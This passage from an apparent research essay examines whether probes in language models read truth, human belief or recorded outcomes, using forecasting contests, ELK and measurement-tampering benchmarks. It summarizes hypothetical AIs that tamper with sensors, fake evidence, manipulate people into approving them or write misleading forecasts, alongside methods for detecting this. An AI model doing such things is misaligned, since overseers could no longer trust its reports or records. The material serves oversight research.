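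Some philosophers go further and hold that a fact gives no support to a theory designed to fit it. Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. If we draw a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and 300 draws are black, the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets are black is well supported, although we built it from those very draws. Similarly, if a tester uses a hundred resolved questions to set the two numbers in Platt scaling, those same questions support the fitted values well, because with only two numbers to set there is little room to fit noise.

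According to Dellsén, accommodation has one advantage over prediction, because nobody can have faked or massaged data to suit a hypothesis that did not yet exist. Eddington was known to favour relativity, and some astronomers suspected him of choosing the photographs that agreed with it, though a second team confirmed the result from an eclipse in 1922. To guard against this kind of bias in a sealed test, the people who declare the outcomes should not see the candidates' forecasts first.

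### Searching for a candidate, or fixing one beforehand

A linear probe on a layer with 4,096 activations has 4,096 adjustable weights and a constant. Suppose we label 1,000 statements true or false by tossing a coin. Unless there are special coincidences among the activations, some setting of the weights and constant will reproduce all 1,000 labels, because a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can split up to 4,097 points in every possible way. The probe will still get only about half of the next 1,000 coin tosses right, so its perfect score on the first 1,000 was no evidence that it could predict new labels.

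Akaike's formula would subtract 4,096 points for those weights, which may be too harsh. As *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses, models that fit noisy data exactly do not always generalize badly. It is simpler to score the probe on statements not used to fit it.

Choosing among finished probes carries the same risk. If 1,024 probes answer ten yes-or-no questions at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets all ten right, although a probe chosen in advance has only a 1 in 1,024 chance. Deborah Mayo illustrates this mistake with a study that compared many details of how parents trained their infants with later traits such as nail-biting. The study found high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. Someone who runs contrast-consistent search on every layer and keeps the most accurate probe is doing much the same thing, even though the search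 itself uses no labels.

So a tester who has searched for a candidate feature needs to test it on facts that the search did not use. Settled facts that nobody has used guard against overfitting just as well as new ones.

If the tester fixed the candidates before looking at any outcomes, a new outcome counts for no more than an old one. In the earlier example with three questions, the outcomes favored candidate A over candidate B by 3.36 to 1. That ratio depends only on the probabilities and the outcomes, so it would be the same if the events had happened a century ago, provided nobody had used them to build the candidates.

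This proviso is hard to meet because a candidate consists of both a probe and the model it reads, and the model's training text may already contain the outcomes. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) argues that definitions of prediction made for scientific theories need translating before we can apply them to such models. For a truth feature, the translation has to cover the model's training as well as the probe's. Dates matter because the training text cannot contain the outcome of an event that has not happened yet. Training a model only on old text would similarly exclude the outcomes of more recent events.

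### Overfitting is one danger, copying people is another

Testing on held-out data protects against overfitting. Testing on facts that no labeler knows also protects against labels that copy human belief. These two protections are easy to confuse because a forecast of next year's events provides both. An ordinary held-out set of human labels protects only against overfitting.

Suppose a language model had existed in 1911, and British physicists had labeled 1,000 physics statements for it. Most of them still believed in the ether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, so they would have labeled "Light travels through an ether" as true. Say 5% of their labels were wrong in this way. A researcher fits probes to 800 randomly chosen statements and holds out the other 200. Later, physicists carry out 100 experiments whose results nobody knew in 1911. Suppose also that the model encodes more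 correct physics than the labelers knew. Three probes might then score as follows.

| Probe | 800 labels used for fitting | 200 held-out labels | 100 later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 800 | 100 | 50 |
| Current-belief candidate | 800 | 200 | 60 |
| Model-belief candidate | 760 | 190 | 80 |

The overfitted probe does no better than chance on the held-out labels, which reveals the overfitting. But the current-belief candidate scores higher on these labels than the model-belief candidate, because the physicists made the same mistakes in the 200 held-out labels as in the other 800. The model-belief candidate loses ten points where it correctly disagrees with the labels, on things like the ether. It scores higher than the current-belief candidate on the later results.

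Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn of the same danger in present-day probes, as does *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024). There is some evidence that a model can represent human belief separately from truth. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods that people of a past era believed from ones they rejected, and its direction was nearly at right angles to that of their truth probe. We can see the difference for past eras because we now have better labels, which we don't yet have for our own era.

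Human labels can still expose other faults if the held-out statements differ enough from those used for fitting. For example, labeled negated sentences reveal errors in many probes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that probes from layers 4 to 10 that were almost perfect on simple affirmative statements ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones.

A researcher can also have the second protection without the first. Sarfati and colleagues trained their probes on the outcomes of forecasts, so the labels did not simply copy what people believed beforehand. Such a probe can still overfit the outcomes it was trained on, and testing for that requires further outcomes.

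The 1911 example also assumes that the model had learned more physics than its labelers knew. If it had learned only what they knew, the two belief candidates would have produced the same answers about the new experiments too.

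## Do language models know things about unsettled questions that people do not?

In the 1911 example, the model had learned more physics than the people who labeled its statements. The test needs such an advantage because outcomes can favor the model-belief candidate over the current-belief candidate only if the model's belief is more accurate than informed opinion on the questions asked. If informed opinion is more accurate, the outcomes may favor the wrong candidate. This should be uncommon, because a model that reasons well will defer to people when it expects them to know better.

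### How a tie can look like a win

Suppose that candidates A and B each favor the right answer on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and always assign a probability of 0.7 to the answer they favor. They may be right on the same 70 questions, in which case they agree on all 100. But they could disagree on as many as 60, with both right on 40 questions, A alone right on 30, and B alone right on the other 30. Each time A alone is right, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each time B alone is right, they shrink by the same factor. After all 60 disagreements, the odds are back where they started, even though A and B carry quite different information.

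Real outcomes will rarely split exactly 30 to 30. If neither candidate is better, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and about 70% of the time the split will be 32 to 28 or more uneven. A split of 32 to 28 already gives odds of 30 to 1, so a tester would often declare a winner between two equally good candidates. The comparison includes only two hypotheses, that A is right in 70% of the disagreements or that B is right in 70% of them, and here both are false. The limit of 1 in 19 on the risk of a wrong verdict doesn't apply here, because it assumes one candidate's probabilities are correct.

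As a safeguard, the tester can add a dummy candidate that averages A and B. It answers 0.5 wherever they disagree, for a penalty of 1 bit per question. If A and B are each right on half of the 60 disagreements, each receives a mean penalty of 1.13 bits per disagreement, so the dummy beats both by about 7.5 bits in total. A would have to be right on at least 37 of the 60 to beat it. If the dummy wins, A and B probably each hold information that the other lacks, and the tester should not name either one the winner.

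### People and machines in forecasting contests

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a tournament in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. One question in spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before March 15. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. It then compares the combined forecast of ten professionals with that of the ten best bots, which it selects on a separate set of questions. When a question resolves yes, the bot team's score is

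100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm and zero means a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03. Roughly speaking, they gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. The score rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, to −0.26 in the summer, which corresponds to about 0.3% less probability. In the units of the Bayesian update, the professionals' advantage fell from 0.29 bits per question to 0.004, and a gap that small would take an enormous number of questions to detect.

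If the two teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. The result therefore gives no reason to think that the professionals are still ahead as a team. It also doesn't show that the teams are equally skilled, since the 93.5% figure implies a margin of error of about six points in either direction. Wilson adds that four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

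In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to both people and bots, for the first time (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Hindustan Times, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a few weeks before the end, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Winning a contest with many entrants takes luck as well as skill, so the team comparison is better evidence of how accurate the bots are.

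Results from ForecastBench support the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the benchmark's organizers could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. On questions from prediction platforms, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median. On questions generated from data such as stock prices and economic statistics, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in the preliminary ranking.

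But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are competing with predictions that have not been updated since. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its statistical adjustment for the different dates becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. On the platform questions, the AI systems can also see the current market price, which summarizes what many people think. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than that price and none clearly beat it. So there is little sign here that AI systems know something that the market price doesn't already reflect.

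As of late 2026, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters are about equally accurate on ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that AI now equals or beats top human performance on such questions, and that researchers still need to find out how far this extends to less familiar kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

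A near tie on average can hide differences between kinds of question. In the spring tournament, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won the others by larger margins. The bots were behind by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but ahead by 3.47 on numeric questions. There were only 27 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions, so these differences could easily be noise. If the bots' numeric advantage is real, a tester could use it by asking whether a quantity will exceed a certain value.

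Even if people and machines tie in forecasting contests, the candidates may still differ in accuracy for another reason. The contests score people's own predictions, while the current-belief candidate represents the model's estimate of what people believe. If that estimate is poor, the candidate will usually forecast worse than the people themselves. The people whose beliefs it estimates may also be less skilled than ten selected professionals. By October 2025, the median forecast from members of the public had fallen to 22nd place on ForecastBench. A candidate that follows ordinary informed opinion may therefore be easier to beat than the contests suggest.

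### Predicting the results of experiments

Models have shown a much larger advantage in predicting how experiments turn out. The best-known study is *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a test called BrainBench. The researchers took abstracts from recent neuroscience papers and made a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different, plausible result. Human experts read both versions and picked the one they thought was real. For the models, the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of each version and counted the more probable one as the model's choice.

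The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the 171 experts 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The models' accuracy fell sharply when they were shown only the sentences containing the results, so they had been using the background and methods. Item difficulty correlated only 0.15 between models and experts, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. We would expect this if the models had picked up patterns in the literature that the experts had not.

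These experiments were already finished and published. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a test on open questions. Its researchers asked which of two AI research ideas, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training, would score better on a set of benchmarks. They collected 1,585 pairs of ideas from papers that came out after the training cutoff of their base model, GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 6,000 other pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers.

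The resulting system was right on 77% of the pairs. On pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while human experts scored 48.9%, no better than chance. It also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which is the most relevant result here because the training text could not have contained the answers.

However, leading models without the extra training performed no better than chance, even with the same search tool. The training may have drawn out knowledge that GPT-4.1 already had. If so, a probe might find that knowledge in the original model. But the training may instead have taught the model something new about which ideas succeed, in which case none of the original model's features could have predicted the results.

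### Which of these posts did a man write?

A labeler may also not know an answer that someone else knows. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which post the man wrote. Five people labeled 100 test pairs and were right 60% of the time. A language model reached 80% without any correct labels, the same accuracy it reached when the researchers supplied the correct answers.

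Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that fit together. It starts with a handful of random labels, often eight, and then repeatedly picks an example, chooses the label that the model considers most likely given all the others, and corrects any contradictions. It tries to make this score as high as possible:

α × (sum of log P(label | its text and all the other labels)) − number of contradictions

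The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept. The second part penalizes contradictions, such as saying both that a man wrote post A rather than post B and that he wrote B rather than A. α sets how much the first part counts relative to the second.

Human labels would have been a poor guide, because people were right only 53.8% of the time on the 48 pairs they labeled as examples for the model. Prompting the model with those examples also failed to bring out its full ability. A candidate that followed human judgment on this task should therefore score near 60%, while one that followed the model's own belief could reach 80%. If both were well calibrated, the second would score about 0.25 bits per pair better once we learned who wrote the posts. That gap is close to the one between professionals and bots in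 mid-2025, but here the model is ahead.

The human figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points because it is based on 100 pairs, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole 20-point difference. People who study writing styles might do better than the five annotators. The model may also have seen some of the posts in training, since they come from a public dataset released in 2006.

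Wen and colleagues also built a task that they expected to defeat their method. They invented a judge who always prefers poems containing the word "sun", and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. A language model can easily detect the word "sun", but nothing made that distinction stand out. For the same reason, a search for truth features could miss something the model knows.

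### Can a model play Darwin without believing him?

The model must not only know something that people do not, but also keep its own belief separate from its representation of what they believe. The role-playing study by Sturgeon and colleagues provides evidence that models can do this. Besides Darwin, the study covered nine other historical figures and five general types of people from the past. For each role, the researchers generated 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as the claim that an ether carries light waves. They compared these with 120 false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. If playing the role changed what the model represents as true, only the first group should move toward "true" on a truth probe.

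They tried four ways of creating a role in Llama 3.3 70B:

- a prompt describing the character
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, placed in the prompt without a name
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, a longer process that trains the model on a written account of the character's worldview and then on descriptions of itself in that role

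For comparison, they studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly on many other topics.

With the prompt, the character's false beliefs still read as false in all 15 roles, only slightly less firmly than the matched falsehoods. The biographical questions and answers had a similar but smaller effect. For the methods that changed the model's weights, the researchers used a scale on which 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also had the model assert the false claims, to see whether it would defend them when challenged and reason from them later.

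| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern beliefs from the character's era. The third uses different statements, and its shift is for the group that moved most, falsehoods about historical evils such as denials of atrocities. Even so, light training clearly changed the model's answers far more than the probe's readings. The model could keep answering as Darwin but retract one of Darwin's mistakes as soon as someone questioned it.

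Heavier training shifted the readings and also rotated the truth direction. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, averaged 0.40 for Open Character Training and was about 0.58 for emergent misalignment. A probe that works on one version of a model may therefore misread the next, so the tester has to freeze the model along with the probes.

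Because we already know whether each statement is true, the study cannot separate the model's belief from present-day opinion, or show that the model knows anything we don't. A next step would be to have the model play a well-informed commentator of 2026 and ask about events whose outcomes are not yet known. If the truth probe's probabilities differed from those the commentator stated, we could later use the outcomes to see which were more accurate.

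### An accurate answer does not guarantee a feature

Most of the evidence that AI systems know things people do not concerns the systems' answers, while the test requires a signal inside one model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical forecasting system as a loop. The model starts with a question and some information, takes an action such as running a search or calling a calculator, adds the result to that information and repeats this until it gives a forecast. The final answer may rest on a document that the model had not seen when it first read the question. In that case, a probe at the end of the original prompt could not have detected the answer.

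The language model sometimes contributes very little to a forecasting system. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment on several systems for forecasting series of numbers, in which removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Combining bots can also improve results. In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The median of ten bots' forecasts is not a belief held by any one of them, so no probe can read it from a single model. Alexander also estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialized systems. A single model's belief, read before the model has searched for anything, is therefore probably less accurate than the contest results suggest.

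On BrainBench, a model can rate the real abstract as more probable than the altered one without having a feature that marks its result as true. The higher probability may come from many small word-by-word predictions about what neuroscience papers usually report. A tester would still have to find a direction in the activations that separates real results from altered ones, and show that the direction also works on other kinds of claim.

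A model can also fail to express what it represents. When Llama plays Darwin, it asserts that the ether exists, although the truth probe still classifies the claim as false. So an ordinary model's poor answers, such as the chance-level scores on AI research ideas, don't prove that it has no useful feature.

Before using any new outcomes, the tester can check for usable knowledge by training and scoring a supervised probe on questions that have already resolved. The tester should compare the probe with the forecasts people made at the time, not just with the base rate. If the probe adds nothing to those forecasts, it would make sense to try another subject or to give the model more evidence before recording its activations.

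## Can agreement with future observations tell truth from a forecast of what will be observed?

A tester compares a candidate with a report about the river, such as a gauge reading, a news story or somebody's memory, and not with the river itself. Whenever the report is wrong, a candidate that forecasts the report has an advantage over one that forecasts the fact.

The scoring rule lets us calculate the advantage. Suppose the model gives probability t to a flood and probability r to the gauge showing a flood. The model-belief candidate answers t and the record candidate answers r. If the gauge decides the question and r is accurate, the model-belief candidate's expected log score is worse by

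r × log₂(r/t) + (1 − r) × log₂((1 − r)/(1 − t))

The gap is zero if t and r are equal and positive otherwise. If a flood is 60% likely and the gauge jams before it reaches four meters in one flood out of ten, r is 0.54 and the gap is only 0.011 bits. But if the model is 95% sure of a flood and 95% sure that the gauge will fail to show one, the gap is 3.8 bits on a single question. So the better a model predicts the errors of a faulty gauge, the more the model-belief candidate is penalized for being right about the flood.

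In practice, the record candidate may still lose because the model has learned much more about rivers than about gauges, or because its feature for the gauge reading is noisy. But an outcome taken from the gauge can never be a reason to prefer the truth to an accurate forecast of the gauge's reading.

### Which questions separate which candidates?

The table below extends the flood example. In every row, informed people expect the river to stay below four meters, but it rises higher. The model correctly predicts both the rise and what will happen to the record.

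| Kind of question | Model-belief | Current-belief | Later-belief | Record | Declared outcome | What the answers separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound instrument | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Current-belief from the other three |
| Faulty instrument | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Model-belief and later-belief from current-belief and record |
| Fact later misreported | Yes | No | No | No | No | Model-belief from the other three |
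| Fact never recorded | Yes | No | No | No answer | None | Model-belief from current-belief and later-belief |

The first two rows are the earlier cases of a working gauge and a gauge jammed by driftwood. In the misreported case, the gauge works, but the agency whose bulletin settles the question misprints the figure and nobody checks. In the last row there is no gauge, and rain washes away the line of mud on the bridge.

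Questions with sound instruments rule out only the current-belief candidate. The model-belief and record candidates give different answers when the instrument is faulty or the fact is misreported, and in both cases the declared outcome matches the record candidate's answer. The model-belief and later-belief candidates give different answers when the fact is misreported or when nobody records it. If the fact is misreported, the declared outcome wrongly favors the later-belief candidate. If nobody records it, there is no outcome to score.

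In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that generalizes the argument about the two reporters in the vault story. In their setting, an evaluator rewards a system for answers that match the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn, every top-scoring system will reproduce them. If the evaluator makes none during training but would make some elsewhere, training that has no preference among the top-scoring systems may produce either an honest system or one that simulates the evaluator.

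The theorem covers training methods that depend only on a system's behavior. A probe reads the model's internals, but a tester who chooses between probes by their scores uses only the probes' answers, so the same reasoning applies. The second result is only that training *may* produce the wrong system, with no estimate of how often it would.

### Would more sensors help?

An obvious remedy is to observe more. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano considers several versions of this idea and looks for a situation in which each would fail. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that the diamond story illustrates.) He is worried about an AI that tampers with the sensors, which is harder to deal with than driftwood.

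One proposal is to install extra cameras or microphones and never ask the system to predict what they will pick up. People look at these held-out readings before they answer questions about the diamond, so they may notice tampering that the ordinary cameras missed. But a human simulator can take the extra readings into account too. It can predict from people's past behavior where they are likely to put a spare camera, and if it is unsure, it can estimate what such a camera would show. In the flood example, a second gauge can expose a candidate that follows only the first, but not one that follows whatever evidence people will end up with.

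Another proposal avoids building most of the sensors. Developers install randomly chosen sensors and train a model to predict each sensor's reading from its description. They then use the model to predict readings for many sensors that don't exist, and show people the results. But every description in training belonged to a real sensor. If the model can detect that a described sensor was never installed, it may treat this as a sign that something odd has happened to the data, and its prediction could be anything. Even a correct prediction may be a faked reading, because an AI that finds and tampers with every sensor in the room would also have tampered with the imaginary one had it been installed.

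People could also run new experiments afterwards. If all the cameras show the diamond, a second AI might explain how to build an X-ray machine that reveals an empty room. This fails if the first AI has also compromised the screen that displays the X-ray, or the equipment that carries out people's instructions. It can also raise a false alarm in an untouched room, because an AI asked for an experiment that reveals tampering might propose one that itself does some tampering.

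Exposing real tampering can take more steps than faking evidence of tampering. In Christiano's counterexample, tampering takes 10N + 100 steps to carry out and N steps to undo. Tampering that took 200 steps can therefore be exposed in ten, and tampering that took 1,100 steps in 100. If somebody can fake evidence of tampering in an untouched room in fewer than 100 steps, the room with 1,100 steps of tampering will look safer than the untouched one.

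Christiano claims only that these failures are possible, and grants that the proposals may work in practice. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that the group values even exotic counterexamples because it wants methods that work in the worst case. No one is going to build tiny machines to falsify a river gauge's readings, and for most forecasting questions the record is nearly always right.

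That is a good reply if the tester only wants a feature that is accurate on similar questions, because a record candidate that is wrong once in a thousand questions does little harm there. But it doesn't help us find out whether the feature we have tracks the truth or the record. If records are nearly always right, the test contains hardly any questions on which the two differ. The difference will matter later if someone uses the winning feature to check a record they have reason to distrust.

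### Judging before the event and after it

The later-belief candidate is a problem even when every instrument works, because events can change the people who judge them. In *Importance of foresight evaluations within ELK*, Uesato distinguishes two ways to decide whether an AI's action is good. In a *foresight* evaluation, people judge the action by its predicted consequences before the AI acts, while in a *hindsight* evaluation they judge it after living through the consequences.

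Christiano and colleagues describe an advertisement that leaves people obsessed with paperclips. We would reject the advertisement if we looked at the predicted future beforehand, but afterwards we would be delighted with our paperclips. Rewarding an AI for approval in hindsight therefore rewards it for manipulating people into approving.

Uesato also points out that an evaluation can look like foresight and still depend on hindsight. If the predicted future is too strange to understand, evaluators may judge it by whether the people in it seem happy. They also rely on hindsight if they see only reports written by people in that future, instead of something lower-level such as camera images, and in the extreme case they just copy a future person's verdict.

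Scoring candidates on outcomes evaluates them in hindsight. This is mostly an advantage for a question about the height of a river, since people know more about a flood after it than before. It is a serious weakness for a question like "Will the new school policy turn out to be a success?" Opinion may shift because the policy worked or because the city ran a good publicity campaign, and a candidate that tracks what people will later believe would predict the final opinion correctly either way. A question about how many pupils pass a certain exam is less prone to this problem, though a school can also make the exam easier.

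Foresight also has a weakness, because people judging a forecast today can reward only what looks good now. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* illustrates this with a fictional model named Requiem. Its developers reward it for accuracy on forecasts that resolve within about a month, and reward longer forecasts based on another model's immediate judgment. Requiem learns to write long-range forecasts that look convincing, although it could have made accurate ones.

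A tester can combine the two by deciding in advance what will count as success and which instrument will measure it, and leaving only the reading for later. Later opinion then can't change the standard, but it can still affect the reading if the instrument is a person.

### Looking for tampering inside the model

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether researchers can find a model's information about faked readings without being told which readings are fake. They built four datasets in which each example has a fact to establish and several readings of it.

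| Data set | Fact | Records | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves a "diamond" in a list | Printed shine, hardness and description of the contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really makes its target profit | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | Three methods beat the baselines, but none came close to a probe trained on the true answers |
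| Text properties | Whether a text meets a stated condition | Three signs of the edits that the condition would trigger | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers |
| Function correctness | Whether a program does what its description asks | Results of test cases | No method beat the simplest baselines |

In one diamond example, the "protector" part of the program alters the code that reports shine and the code that describes the contents. The "robber" part then replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness. The records of hardness, shine and contents all indicate a diamond, even though it is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where the records indicate a diamond that is there.

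Each data set has a *trusted* part, made of simple cases in which the records always match the fact. The diamond data set had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 *untrusted* ones, which used more complicated actions. A tenth of the untrusted programs were fake positives. The detection methods could use the records for every program, but not the true answers for the untrusted ones.

The best method overall, *probing for evidence of tampering*, uses cases where tampering only partly succeeded. If the hardness reading indicates a diamond but the printed description does not, something has interfered with the records. The researchers trained a language model to predict all the records, then trained a probe on its activations to distinguish cases with contradictory records from trusted cases. They applied the probe to cases where every record was positive. The method works if successful tampering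 produces activations similar to those for partly successful tampering.

Christiano described a case where a similar idea would fail. An AI might install a device that cuts its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any slip would stop the tampering altogether, so there would be no botched versions to learn from. The text-properties and function-correctness data also lack strong evidence of failed tampering. Roger and colleagues weren't sure whether this reflects a realistic weakness of the methods or an unrealistic feature of the data.

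Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) report in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that probing for evidence of tampering originally scored 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories, but 0.985 and 0.961 in their own runs. They suspect that random differences in training explain the change, and caution against comparing the two sets of results directly.

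Daniels and colleagues also tried an algorithm, ACE, that needs no botched fakes. It trains two classifiers that both fit the trusted cases, and pushes them to disagree confidently on some fraction of the new ones. One classifier should then follow the records and the other the fact. Because the tampering in these data only conceals that a diamond is missing, the classifier that answers "no diamond" where they disagree should be the one following the fact. ACE came within 0.01 of the best score on the diamonds without seeing any of the untrusted records. It did less well on the stories but still clearly beat the simple baselines. However, somebody has to guess how often the two classifiers should disagree, and the classifiers may disagree over something irrelevant.

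These results show that a model can carry information about a fact separately from its prediction of the records, but the models may have detected the fact in a shallow way. When Roger and colleagues replaced the programming words in the diamond programs with random letters, the methods worked about as well as before, which suggests that the model relied more on patterns in the data than on an understanding of code. In the stories, a fake positive often contains an explicit plan to forge a website or deceive the auditor. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that on three other kinds of bad behavior, probe scores fell by 8 to 38 points out of 100 after the researchers removed the text that gave the behavior away. Nobody trained an AI to evade these detectors, which would be a much harder test.

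A more ambitious approach is to find out why the model predicts a given record. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a robber who swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video. The picture normally stays the same because light keeps bouncing off the same stable object, but here it stays the same because the robber copied the diamond carefully. If we could find the normal explanation inside the model, we could check whether it also covers a new case. The center did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation" when it proposed this.

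Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried simpler detectors, which flag cases where a model's internal features differ a lot from those seen in training. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

### True, or only right about what we can observe?

Philosophers of science have a related dispute about theories. Bas van Fraassen calls a theory *empirically adequate* if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. A theory of electrons could be empirically adequate even if there were no electrons, as long as it predicted every observable effect correctly. His view, constructive empiricism, is that the aim of science is only to produce empirically adequate theories, and that accepting a theory doesn't require believing its claims about unobservable things. The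 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* describes the view as highly influential, though it has few adherents.

The record candidate isn't empirically adequate, because an empirically adequate candidate must be right about everything observable, including what nobody observes. The height of a river is observable even if nobody is there, because a person standing on the bridge would see it. When the gauge jams, the record candidate is wrong about that height. It fits only the observations that somebody actually made, with the instruments they actually used. So even someone who agrees with van Fraassen has a reason to want the model-belief candidate.

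Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes data equivalence from empirical equivalence. Two theories are *data equivalent* if they fit all the data collected so far, and *empirically equivalent* if they agree about everything that could be observed, which is a much stronger condition. The model-belief and record candidates may be data equivalent after a test, but a better gauge could still separate them.

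The discovery of Neptune, which Friedl and colleagues use to illustrate hidden facts, shows how a new observation can favor one of two accounts that fit the same data. In the 1840s, astronomers inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. A formula that merely described the irregularities would have fitted the same data without assuming a planet. In September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune about one degree from its predicted position. The formula alone gave no reason to expect a planet there.

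*Underdetermination* is the problem that evidence may not settle what we should believe. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* separates two forms of it, and both apply here. The first is that a theory makes predictions only when combined with other assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't show whether the theory or one of the assumptions is wrong. If the model-belief candidate predicts a flood and the gauge shows none, either the candidate or the gauge could be wrong. The second is that the same evidence may support several theories, as it does when two candidates match every outcome.

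Worrall is a realist, so he thinks we have good reason to believe our best theories, and he isn't troubled by rival theories that fit the data equally well. Anyone can construct such a rival by adding exceptions to a successful theory until it fits, but the data don't then support the two theories equally. He made the same point about the wavelength of sodium light.

The realist's reply deals well with some rivals. A candidate that follows the truth except on Tuesdays in March would have to be built out of exceptions, and we have no reason to expect a model to contain it. But the reply does not rule out the most important rival, the record candidate. Training text is full of gauge readings, official figures and news reports, so even before seeing any outcomes we would expect a model to have a feature for what a source will report.

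### What can a tester still do?

The tester can at least score the candidates on a different instrument. Suppose that 1,000 floods pass two gauges, and each gauge misses 100 of them. One candidate always matches gauge A, including its misses, while the model-belief candidate is right about every flood. If we score both on gauge B, the model-belief candidate matches it on 900 floods. If the misses are independent, both gauges record about 810 floods and both miss about ten, so the gauge-A candidate matches gauge B on about 820 and scores lower.

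But if the same driftwood always jams both gauges, the gauge-A candidate matches B on all 1,000 floods and wins easily. The candidates tie when the gauges share half their misses. Two instruments of the same make, or two newspapers that rely on the same press release, may well share more than half. A candidate that followed gauge B would match every time, so it is best to use an instrument that the model has had little chance to learn about.

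Friedl and colleagues describe a weather-reporting system whose wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. If its developers check its answers against a second station, a capable system will stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other measurements. But neither station measures sunshine, so this check would not show whether the system reports what it really believes about sunshine.

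Some records contain errors that people later correct. Governments, for example, publish a first estimate of economic growth and revise it as more data come in. Scoring the candidates on the revised figure favors a candidate that tracks actual growth over one that tracks the first estimate. The tester should score every question this way. If the tester used only the questions where the revision changed the answer, a candidate that simply contradicted the first estimate would score well.

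Knowing the direction of an error also helps. Driftwood can make this gauge miss a flood, but it can't make the gauge report a flood that didn't happen. So if two candidates differ only because one follows the gauge, the one that answers "no flood" where they disagree must be the one following the gauge. This reasoning, which ACE uses for the diamond, doesn't use up any outcomes.

The tester can also change the fact while keeping the record fixed, for example by heating a sample while the thermometer's display is stuck at 20 degrees. Across many trials, only a candidate that follows the temperature rather than the display should change with the heater. The tester knows the temperature from a second record, the heater's settings, so this test also relies on an independent instrument, but one that the tester controls.

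None of these remedies separates the model-belief candidate from the later-belief candidate. To score a question about a real event, the tester has to form a belief about what happened, and a candidate that forecasts this belief perfectly will match the score every time, however good the tester's instruments are.

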